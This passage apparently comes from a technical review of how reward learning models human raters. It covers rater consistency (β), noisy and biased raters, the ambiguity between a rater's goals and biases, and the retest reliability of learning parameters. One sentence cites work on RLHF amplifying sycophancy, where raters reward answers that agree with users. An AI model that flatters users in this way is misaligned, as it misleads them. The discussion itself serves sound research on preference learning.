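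In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the same change raised the average from 396 to 756. This gain is uncertain because there were only five runs per condition and their results varied widely. In both tasks, the program also received each rater's β for every comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that this would not be possible with people.

A less consistent rater is sometimes more useful. Suppose A is slightly better than B. A perfectly consistent rater chooses A every time, so their labels show which is better but not by how much. If a rater sometimes chooses B, their labels also show that the gap is small. One label gives β²p(1 − p) of information about the size of the gap, where p is the probability that the rater chooses A. For a gap of 1, that is 0.20 for a rater with β = 1, 0.42 with β = 2 and 0.28 with β = 4.

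*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested a way of choosing which rater to ask, using a simulated restaurant recommender. The recommender had 21 raters with known βs from 0 to 4 and had to learn how much cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness were worth. At each of 100 steps, it asked the rater whose answer should improve its estimates most. Over 100 repetitions, this method did better than always asking the most consistent rater, asking one at random or always asking a rater with β = 1. The recommender mostly chose very consistent raters at first, because they quickly establish which option is better. Later it chose noisier raters, whose mistakes help to measure how much better that option is.

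This only works with moderate noise. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a program learns which conferences suit a student by consulting three simulated professors with βs of 0, 0.01 and 50. They note that the second professor can sometimes be more informative than the third. But measuring one gap in score with a standard error of 2 points would take about 10,000 of the second professor's answers, on a scale where the most relevant papers score 8.

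Their program had to learn what the student would find relevant while making recommendations. It earned more reward when it could choose which professor to ask than when it was assigned one at random. They also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were a symptom survey and two kinds of COVID-19 test. None of these three papers fitted a β to a human rater.

The results give developers looking for bad raters a reason not to dismiss everyone with a low β. A moderately noisy rater can be worth keeping if the reward model accounts for the noise, because the harm comes from treating that rater's labels as more reliable than they are.

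### The harm of overestimating consistency

Ghosal and colleagues studied this harm in simulated grid worlds, where a robot infers what a person wants from several kinds of feedback. They compared a fitted β with the usual default of 1. When the simulated person was much noisier than the default implied, the robot learned the reward badly with the default and significantly better with the fitted β. Underestimating β harmed learning much less than overestimating it.

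They give a mathematical reason for the asymmetry. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is among the best explanations of their choices, whatever β the robot assumes. If the person does make a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true rewards falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Suppose the robot only has to decide whether A is one point better than B or one point worse. Each label multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen option by exp(β), which is 1.2 if the robot assumes β = 0.2 and 148 if it assumes β = 5. If the rater's true β is 0.2, they choose the worse option 45% of the time, and there is a 41% chance that most of their first five labels will be wrong. In that case, a robot that assumes β = 5 would give odds of at least 148 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer. With the correct β, the odds in favor of the wrong answer would be at most 2.7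 to 1.

This example depends on the rewards having a fixed size, as they did in the grid worlds. If the reward model's scale is not fixed, assuming a β that is five times too high for everyone makes all the scores five times smaller. Their order stays the same, although the penalty in later training becomes relatively stronger. Errors in the ratios between raters' β values are more serious. For example, setting β to 1 for everyone gives careless raters too much weight and careful raters too little.

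Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some paid too much attention to the most intense moments, and some were too optimistic. Fitting β helped with the first two biases, but it usually did worse than a model given the exact bias. For the optimistic people, it did no better than the default.

The fitted β was similar across calibration reward functions for short-sighted people but varied much more for optimistic people. With some biases, therefore, a β fitted on one version of a game does not carry over even to another version of the same game. For extremely short-sighted people, β was stable and the model fitted well, but many different rewards explained the behavior about equally well, so a stable β does not guarantee that the model can identify the right reward.

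Their test with real people had seven participants. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers fitted β on four of the functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult. People were nearly perfect on comparisons, and the fitted β was merely no worse than the default there. The study offers little evidence that fitting β improves learning from people's comparisons, the kind of feedback that preference labels record.

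### When different values look like noise

All of these methods compare each rater with a shared set of scores. Suppose those scores rate detailed answers one point higher than short ones on every topic, but one rater prefers detailed answers on half the topics, such as medicine, and short answers on the other half, such as cooking. The rater applies these preferences consistently, choosing the detailed answer 73% of the time on the first half and 27% on the second.

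Overall, the rater chooses the detailed answer 50% of the time, so the fitted β is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. A rater who chose by coin toss would get the same estimate, even though this rater's β is 1 when measured against their own preferences.

Repeating some comparisons would help to tell the two raters apart. If each answer is independent of the last, the coin-tosser will repeat an answer 50% of the time and the rater with unusual preferences 61% of the time. With 100 repeated pairs, that difference is about twice the standard error. Breaking the choices down by topic would distinguish the raters sooner, if the developer picked the right topics.

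A mistaken β also affects the reward model. Suppose 60% of raters think A is one point better than B, 40% think B is one point better than A, and everyone judges by their own view with a β of 1. A wins 55% of comparisons, so a standard reward model scores it 0.19 points above B. If a developer instead fits a separate β to each rater, with no negative values allowed and the scale set so that the majority's β is 1, and the raters are similarly divided on everything they judge, the minority gets a β of 0. This makes the minority look incompetent and raises A's lead to a full point, so the scores no longer reflect the disagreement.

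Freedman and colleagues assume that all raters share one utility function, and Barnett and colleagues leave raters with different reward functions to future work. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, which could lead a system to consult some groups less often. The example above shows how this could happen even if every group is equally careful.

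One alternative to a single β per rater is to give each rater a separate β for each category of prompt, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) do in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method chooses the comparison and the rater together, looking for the combination that most reduces uncertainty about the reward model.

Their theory and main simulations assume that the βs are known. The simulations had 20 raters and five topics. After 1,000 labels, the average error in the reward parameters was 3.30 with random selection, 2.16 when the method chose only the raters, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons and 1.25 when it chose both. Knowing every rater's β was therefore less useful than picking good comparisons. The method still worked well when the researchers added errors to the βs, but the errors always made the βs too high, and they affected only the choice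 of rater and comparison, not the interpretation of the answers.

Fitting a separate β for each topic would only partly help with the rater who wants brevity about cooking. If β cannot be negative, the rater would get a 1 on the medical half and a 0 on the cooking half, and the developer would conclude that this person knows medicine and guesses about cooking. Allowing negative values would give −1 for cooking and reveal the reversal, but the developer still could not tell whether the rater had misread the instructions or disagreed with everyone else.

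Liu and colleagues estimated βs from human data in one experiment, using 42,306 comparisons derived from scores in PRISM. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, averaging 137 comparisons for each combination of group and topic. To fix the scale, they set every group's β to 1 on the first topic. Fixing one group's β would have been enough if the groups share a reward function. Fixing all 14 assumes that the groups are equally consistent on that topic, so the estimates can't show any real difference between them there.

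They then trained reward models on 5,000 selected labels and used each model to pick the best of two to four responses. Selecting both raters and comparisons led to responses with an average human score of 69.7, against 68.7 with random selection (p < 0.001). Selecting only the raters gave 69.3, and selecting only the comparisons gave 68.4. The gain is small, and because each β describes a group, it can't be used to identify one unreliable person. The test scores also came from PRISM's own raters, so a bias that most of them shared would have been treated as correct.

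## Why choices alone cannot separate a rater's biases from a rater's goals

Suppose a rater picks the shorter answer in every comparison. They may value brevity, or they may prefer long answers but have misread the screen and be clicking the answer they like less. Or they may value accuracy but be too tired to read, so they click whichever answer looks quicker to deal with. The labels are the same in all three cases, but they should be handled differently in each.

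| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Picks the preferred response | Keep the labels, or explain the target again |
| Long answers | Picks the less preferred response | Reverse the labels |
| Accurate answers | Doesn't read, picks the shorter one | Discard the labels and shorten the shifts |

The same problem arises with flattery. Raters who favor answers that agree with the user may be rewarding agreement for its own sake, or, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out, they may share the user's misconception and think the answer is true.

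### A goal and a process

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in general terms. They treat behavior as the product of two hidden parts. A reward function R describes what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into actions, with whatever biases the person has. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation:

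p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior π and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behavior) produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Observing more choices doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This ambiguity can reverse the inferred scores, whereas uncertainty about β, which sets how reliably a rater picks the higher-scored option, only stretches or shrinks them.

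Loss sensitivity (λ) has the same weakness. In the orchid example, one rater valued response A at 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0. This rater may be loss-averse, with λ = 2, or may sincerely think that the two wrong details do twice as much damage as the developers supposed, which means a flaw score of 3 and λ = 1. The labels depend only on λ multiplied by the flaw score, so they can't show which is true. A λ fitted with the developers' flaw scores therefore measures only how far the rater departs from the developers' weighting.

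Choices can be ambiguous even when a rater reads some of the pairs. Suppose a tired rater reads one pair in five, picks the accurate answer in 90% of those, and clicks on the shorter answer in all the others. The shorter answer then wins 98% of the time when it is the accurate one and 82% of the time when it isn't. An alert rater with β = 1 who reads everything would produce the same percentages if they valued brevity at 2.7 points and accuracy at 1.2. We therefore can't tell from these percentages whether the rater wants the accurate answer every time or usually wants the short answer even when it is wrong.

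Pairs with larger differences in accuracy could distinguish these two formulas. The tired rater would still pick the shorter answer at least 80% of the time, however inaccurate it was, and the alert rater would not. But this would rule out only one explanation, and others would fit the new data equally well.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. For the rater who always picks the shorter answer, they include:

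- The rater wants nothing and clicks on the shorter answer by rule.
- The rater's only goal is to click on the shorter answer, and they pursue it perfectly.
- The rater's only goal is to avoid clicking on the shorter answer, and they always do the opposite of what they want.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of the behavior itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because every complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior. Negating both the goal and the process also leaves the behavior unchanged, as it did with the scores and β, and makes the program hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a rater likes or dislikes what they choose.

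Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation would be much longer than the absurd ones because it would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to specify that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is a single symbol.

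This ambiguity matters to a developer who wants to correct the labels, but not to one who only wants to predict the next label, because the competing explanations make the same prediction. For the same reason, more labels can't change the explanations' relative odds, as the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains. If a developer starts out thinking the rater is ten times as likely to love brevity as to be misreading the screen, the odds will still be ten to one after a million labels.

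People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observing behavior alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones would be enough.

### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That still allows the double minus sign, where reversing both the planner and the goals leaves the choices unchanged, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

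The researchers tested this on simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One simulated person planned perfectly, and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each also had a version that made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planning from up to 8,000 demonstrations and used it to infer the rewards. Each score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by relying on the inferred rewards.

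| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning from scratch predicted people's actions better than any other method but recovered almost nothing about what they wanted. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new grids, and no other method reached 64%. A developer who chose between models of a rater by their accuracy on held-out labels could likewise pick one that is wrong about the rater's goals.

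For the simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planning formula scored 98.1%, while the neural network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their full results are more favorable to learning. The study tested only simulated people, and across all twelve of them the exact formula averaged just 71.9% and did very badly with some of the noisy ones.

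### What a bias can reveal

A bias can help an observer infer someone's goals if the observer models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing however much they valued speed, so their driving revealed almost nothing about that preference. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake only if they valued speed enough. An observer who knew how far ahead this driver planned got about half the information needed to identify their preferences.

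In small random environments, every bias that Chan and colleagues simulated improved the inference at some strength, except the one based on loss aversion. Their formula for loss aversion also shrinks large rewards, so the extra weight on losses may not be the reason it didn't help. Still, the result gives no reason to expect loss-averse raters to be especially informative.

When the observer treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than its guess before seeing any behavior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they could not see a larger one farther away, and the observer inferred that the two were worth nearly the same. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often worked better than assuming noise. The standard reward model also treats raters as merely noisy.

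Chan and colleagues used simulations because researchers can check an inferred reward only if they know what the person really wants. For real people, including raters, they would have to learn this from choices or statements, and interpreting those requires an assumption about the person's biases.

### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a small error matters in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured model error with the KL divergence, which expresses how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

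Hong and colleagues first prove that a tiny error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any set of observed actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible value. This person has a strong extra liking for the exact actions in the data. The liking covers such a narrow range around each action that it hardly changes the person's overall behavior, but the reward is inferred only from those actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to preference labels, because a choice between two responses doesn't lie on a continuous scale.

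Their other theorem limits the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The result requires that a single reward function fit the data best and that the choice probabilities be strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of each choice's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Informally, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never switch them to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, but they also give a simple navigation task where it fails.

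For a Bradley–Terry label, the bend equals the information the label gives about the gap, β²p(1 − p). With β = 1, it is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and 0.007 when one leads by five points. The multiplier 2/c is therefore 8 for equal responses but about 300 if gaps can be as large as five points, so the guarantee is weak for pairs with large gaps. An error within the theorem's limit can also reverse a ranking. For example, the orchid rater with λ = 2 leads the reward model to learn a gap of −1 instead of 0.5, which puts the wrong response first.

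Assuming that a single reward best fits a rater's choices sets aside the ambiguity between the rater's goal and the process by which the rater chooses. Hong and colleagues say they treat this ambiguity as a separate problem.

Their test with human data used Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers combined everyone's play into one imitation of a human player and tried to infer the pad's position from it. Their error fell as they made their assumed model more like the human player. The test did not use preference labels or estimate anything for individual players, and it was possible only because the researchers knew where the pad was.

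Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that real data rarely have a single best-fitting reward and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. In their own analysis, a slightly wrong assumption about how much people value future rewards, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can cause very large errors. These assumptions matter less when a rater compares two finished answers than when someone carries out a sequence of actions.

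### A bias that looks like a different world

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar ambiguity exists for people who learn from results. Suppose two options succeed 50% and 80% of the time, and a biased user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user perceives success rates of 75% and 90%, and so behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed at those rates. In simulations, classifiers trained on thousands of choice histories did no better than chance at telling the biased users from the unbiased ones. An observer who could see the payoffs could tell them apart.

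Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict one's expectations, was easier to expose. When Biechy and colleagues made one option fail repeatedly, biased users kept choosing it after unbiased users had abandoned it. Sixteen forced failures separated the two groups almost completely. The test can't detect a bias that doesn't depend on expectations. Biechy and colleagues had no human data, and they consider sixteen failures in a row too disruptive for real use. They leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

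### Settling the matter by assumption

Developers can also choose between explanations by making an assumption. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 discards it and 0 reverses it. With this much freedom, almost any set of scores could fit the labels, so the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable. If most raters picked short answers because they were tired, the method would tend to treat the careful minority's labels as errors.

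In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge which labels look biased, then lower β for those labels. They assume a true preference lies behind each biased choice. They also needed 20 examples with known labels for each type of bias, to correct cases where the language model had the direction backwards.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) relies on psychological assumptions about which differences between options drive people's choices, and reports better preference learning in experiments with 450 and 449 people. This is useful for prediction, but Shah and colleagues' results show that a model can predict choices well and still infer the wrong goals.

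Richer feedback only partly helps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences among different types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Even a correct list of types would describe what raters choose, not why. Asking raters for their reasons is also unreliable. In earlier experiments described in *Aligning to Illusions*, researchers secretly swapped people's choices between faces. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made.

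### Known answers and known payoffs

In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that he has the better cards. If she could see that Bob's hand was weaker, calling would suggest that she wants the money, and folding would suggest that she wants him to win. Even this inference requires some assumptions about Alice, such as that she isn't acting against her own goals.

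Developers can do something similar by planting comparisons with known answers. Suppose they add 20 pairs to the ordinary work, ask for the factually correct answer and pay a bonus for each right choice. The shorter answer is correct in ten pairs. A rater who likes brevity but reads carefully and wants the bonus should get nearly all 20 right. A rater who has misread the screen and keeps clicking the wrong response should get almost none. A rater who is too tired to read and always picks the shorter answer will get exactly ten.

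This works only if the bonus replaces the rater's own goal without changing how the rater chooses. A rater who prefers brevity and ignores the bonus would also get ten, and a bonus might make a tired rater more attentive. The second problem is worse if raters can recognize the planted pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for raters whose labels change over time. Errors on such items can also be counted directly, and the count is another simple baseline that a fitted parameter has to outperform.

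Gambling and slot-machine tasks provide more information because the researcher sets every payoff. When someone refuses a coin toss that wins £4 or loses £3, the researcher can use that choice to help estimate their sensitivity to losses (λ) without deciding how bad a factual mistake is. The researcher still has to separate loss sensitivity from risk aversion.

To apply that λ to labels, a developer must also assume that the person uses the same process to weigh two wrong details about an orchid as to weigh the loss of £3. Shah and colleagues assumed a shared process only across variations of one grid task, and still called this a strong assumption. They expect people to have different biases in different tasks because they use task-specific rules of thumb. A marking scheme like the one suggested for calibrating β would require a much weaker assumption if raters applied it to real comparisons.

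## Testing the same people twice: a laboratory study and a crowdworker study that disagree

A λ estimated from a gambling task reflects a lasting trait of the rater only if retesting gives a similar λ. Two studies from 2023 retested people weeks later to check such parameters and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One tested volunteers at University College London and judged most of the parameters reliable enough to be promising for psychiatry. The other tested workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and judged the usual learning tasks and models unsuitable for drawing conclusions about individuals.

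### Two weeks apart in London

Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, had 50 healthy adults do two 15-minute tasks and repeat them two weeks later. One was a four-armed bandit, a game modeled on slot machines. On each of 200 turns, participants chose one of four boxes and could get a win, a loss, both or neither. The odds kept drifting, so participants had to keep learning. The best-fitting model had one learning rate (α) for wins, another for losses, and a lapse rate. It also had separate sensitivities to wins and losses, which multiply the value of each outcome, in place of a single β.

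In the other task, participants saw the payoffs and chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, but never learned the outcomes of the gambles. The researchers used the first 90 choices to find the offers that left each person undecided. They then presented 120 choices with offers around that point and used these to estimate λ, risk aversion and β.

| Task | Parameter | ICC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
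| Bandit | Learning rate for wins | 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.75 |
| Bandit | Learning rate for losses | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.77 |
| Bandit | Sensitivity to wins | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.70 |
| Bandit | Sensitivity to losses | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| Bandit | Lapse rate | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Gambling | Loss sensitivity (λ) | 0.68 | 0.50 to 0.81 |
| Gambling | Risk aversion | 0.78 | 0.55 to 0.89 |
| Gambling | Choice consistency (β) | 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.89 |

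The gambling parameters did best, although they also shifted a little. On average, participants were less averse to losses and risk in the second session, and more consistent. A fixed cutoff, such as λ above 2, would therefore have flagged fewer people that time.

The lapse rate would be the most useful parameter for finding careless raters, but its reliability was close to zero. Its recovery from simulated data was also poor, partly because participants hardly differed in it. Mkrtchian and colleagues suggest replacing it with a constant. The average lapse rate seemed to rise sharply between sessions, but the rise was no longer significant when they fitted both sessions with one shared group distribution. The lapse rate might be easier to measure in a pool that included people clicking at random, because it would vary more between raters.

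The researchers also used each person's parameters from the first session to predict their choices in the second. In the gambling task, the model assigned an average probability of 68% to the choices people made, against 50% for guessing. A person's own parameters predicted their choices better than the group average did (p < 0.001). In the bandit task, the average probability was 42%, against 25% for guessing. People's own parameters predicted their choices better than other participants' parameters did (p = 0.003), but not significantly better than the group average (p = 0.30).

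The design probably helped the gambling parameters in this comparison. A person with λ = 2 mostly saw gambles near their break-even point, such as winning 20 points or losing 10. If the group's average λ were 1.5, predictions based on that average would have this person accepting most of those gambles, but they would refuse about half.

### Five weeks apart on Mechanical Turk

In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) retested workers after five weeks. One group played a two-armed bandit with eight pairs of pictures. Each pair appeared 20 times, and the better picture had a fixed 70% or 80% chance of the better outcome. Another group did a reversal learning task, choosing between a circle and a square 250 times. The better shape changed once a worker was mostly choosing it, or after at most 16 turns. The final analysis covered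 69 workers on the bandit and 47 on reversal learning.

The researchers compared three ways of fitting the same models. Maximum likelihood fits each person separately. Maximum a posteriori estimation also does this, but uses the group's distribution to make unusual values less likely. Hierarchical estimation fits the group and its members together. These are the ICCs for a model with β and separate learning rates for gains and losses.

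| Task and parameter | Each person alone | With a group prior | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, learning from gains | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Bandit, learning from losses | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Bandit, β | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Reversal, learning from gains | 0.10 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Reversal, learning from losses | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Reversal, β | about 0 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Using information about the group made a large difference to β but much less difference to the learning rates. A few extreme estimates can greatly lower an ICC, and a group distribution makes those estimates less extreme. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (2024), for example, removing the most influential data points raised one parameter's ICC from 0.04 to 0.40.

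A more detailed model did not solve the problem. When Schaaf and colleagues added a parameter for how much people learn about the option they didn't choose, the ICC for learning from losses in the reversal task fell from 0.56 to 0.28 in the hierarchical fit.

The two studies disagree partly because they label reliability differently. An ICC of 0.60 counts as "good" on the scale used in London and "moderate" on the one Schaaf and colleagues used. But the ICCs for the two bandit learning rates were also far apart, at 0.60 and 0.63 in London and 0.22 for both on Mechanical Turk.

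### How learning rate and consistency trade off

A fit can confuse someone who learns slowly but chooses consistently with someone who learns faster but chooses more erratically. Suppose two options both start with an expected value of 0, and one of them pays 1 every time a player picks it. After n wins, the player expects 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ from that option, and the chance of picking it again is

σ(β[1 − (1 − α)ⁿ])

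When α and n are small, the part in square brackets is close to nα, so the choices depend almost entirely on the product of α and β. A player with α = 0.05 and β = 4 has the same product as one with α = 0.1 and β = 2. After one win, both have a 55% chance of repeating the choice. After three wins, the chances are 64% and 63%, a difference that would take tens of thousands of choices to detect. The chances differ clearly only after a long run of wins, such as 93% and 85% after 20 wins.

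With limited data, an error that raises the estimate of α therefore tends to lower the estimate of β. Both estimates can change a lot between sessions even if the person behaves similarly. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), people's average sensitivity to outcomes, which works like β, almost tripled between the first session and another three days later, while the learning rate for rewards fell. The trade-off between estimates could produce these opposite changes, but so could practice, if people were still learning how the task worked on the first day.

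### Simulated workers who never change

Schaaf and colleagues used simulations to check whether fitting problems could explain their low figures. They created 100 artificial workers with parameters resembling those of the real ones. Each artificial worker did the task twice, with its parameters unchanged and as many trials as a real worker. Any difference between its two estimates therefore came from chance in the task or its choices, or from the fitting.

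| Task and parameter | ICC, simulated workers | ICC, real workers | Real divided by simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, learning from gains | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Bandit, learning from losses | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Bandit, β | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Reversal, learning from gains | 0.58 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Reversal, learning from losses | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Reversal, β | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

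The hierarchical fit also recovered most of the true values well. In the bandit, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.84 for β, 0.87 for learning from losses and 0.63 for learning from gains. When each person was fitted alone, the correlations were 0.61, 0.79 and 0.48. Learning from gains was the hardest to recover in both tasks, which partly explains its low reliability. Poor recovery can't explain why the reliability of learning from losses was 0.86 in simulated bandit players and only 0.22 in real ones.

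The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how closely people's underlying values in the two sessions were correlated, after allowing for measurement error. It assumes that the simulation was realistic, and there are two reasons to doubt that. First, fitted values contain estimation error, so they tend to be more spread out than true values. If the artificial workers differed from one another more than the real ones did as a result, the simulated ICCs are too high. Second, the artificial workers followed the model exactly, which real workers may not do.

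Real workers may not learn the way the model assumes. Someone who tries both pictures a few times, then settles on one and ignores the results, has no single learning rate. Their fitted α would depend on when they stopped paying attention, which could easily differ between sessions. Schaaf and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that people's learning may truly have changed. They found slight evidence that mood mattered: in the bandit, workers who reported more stress learned faster from losses, and happier workers learned more slowly from them. But these were the only two significant results among twelve comparisons in the hierarchical fit, and neither was in the reversal task. With only two sessions, researchers can't tell whether a person changed or the model describes that person badly, which is one reason later researchers tested people every week.

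### Reasons for the disagreement

Chance may explain some of the gap between the bandit results. With 69 people, an ICC of 0.22 has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.43, which just overlaps the London intervals. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* (Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to find how many people a retest study needs for a stable estimate. Estimating the share of variation due to differences between people to within 0.05, with 80% confidence, required 68 people for a typical model parameter and 167 for a typical simple measure, such as accuracy. Neither 2023 study was large by this standard, but the gap is so wide that chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

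The two studies used different bandit tasks, which may explain why their results disagree. In London, the odds drifted for 200 turns, so participants had a reason to keep learning. On Mechanical Turk, each pair of pictures had fixed odds, so a worker who found the better picture early had little left to learn. The reversal task also required continued learning, and its results for β and learning from losses were better than the bandit's. The near-zero result for learning from gains doesn't fit this explanation.

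The longer interval might also explain the disagreement, but other studies show no simple relation between time and reliability. Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, retested 49 online participants after only about three days, and the ICCs for their model's three parameters were about 0, 0.24 and 0.48. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) reports a six-week retest of parameters for how people explore uncertain options. Their ICCs were between 0.47 and 0.51 in two bandit tasks, and 0.11 and 0.30 in a third task. In *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development*, young people returned about every nine months. The correlations for their learning parameters were between 0.11 and 0.48 over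 the first three sessions and rose to the fair-to-good range over the last two. Familiarity with a task may therefore matter more than the time between sessions.

Crowdworkers may be less careful than laboratory volunteers, but that probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the two studies. The workers in Schaaf and colleagues' study also filled in a short personality questionnaire twice, and its ICCs were between 0.67 and 0.93, which careless clicking would have lowered too.

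Williams and colleagues provide better evidence that online workers' parameters can be repeatable. They gave 150 people on Prolific, another online platform, a 150-turn reversal task twice, about 12.5 days apart. All the parameters of their best model had good to excellent reliability when the fit used the group's distribution, but reliability was poor when they fitted each person alone. The best model had one learning rate and separate sensitivities to wins and losses. A version with two learning rates and two βs had poor to good reliability, so splitting the learning rate may explain some of the instability in Schaaf and colleagues' study.

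Before the analysis, Williams and colleagues removed 58 people whose choices were no better than chance in at least one session. This is sensible for studying learning, but a developer may be looking for exactly such people, and a reliability figure calculated without them is weak evidence about them.

Dropout creates a similar problem. In London, 50 of 54 participants completed both sessions. On Mechanical Turk, 142 workers completed the first bandit session, 93 completed the second, and 69 met the quality criteria both times. For reversal learning, the numbers were 154, 64 and 47. The workers who remained were probably more diligent than average, which should have made their parameter estimates more precise. They may also have been more alike, which lowers the ICC. The remaining workers' data can't show which effect was larger.

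### How far to trust the gambling results

Schaaf and colleagues did not use a gambling task, so their results don't contradict the London figures for λ and β, but other gambling studies cast some doubt on those figures. Mkrtchian and colleagues cite earlier retest correlations of 0.25 to 0.61 for loss aversion and 0.30 to 0.60 for β. In *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment* (2017), people with and without depression came back for up to four visits. The average correlation between visits was 0.54 to 0.57 for risk preference and 0.48 to 0.57 for choice consistency. By contrast, *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* reports a correlation of 0.95 for loss aversion after about a week, but in only 17 people.

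*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (2025) estimates an average reliability of 0.25 for behavioral tasks and 0.61 for measures that ask people how inclined they are to take risks. A developer who wants a stable measure of a rater's caution might therefore do better with a short questionnaire than with an ordinary gambling task, though stable answers may not predict the rater's labels.

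Mkrtchian and colleagues think their calibrated offers may explain the better results. A choice is most informative about λ when the person is nearly undecided. Almost everyone accepts a gamble that wins 50 points or loses 5, so accepting it provides very little information about λ. A gamble that wins 20 or loses 10 separates people with λ below 2 from people with λ above 2. In the gambling task in Pike and colleagues' 2026 study, people made only 45 choices, with the amounts in a fixed range. Simulated recovery was good for λ and β and excellent for most of the study's other parameters.

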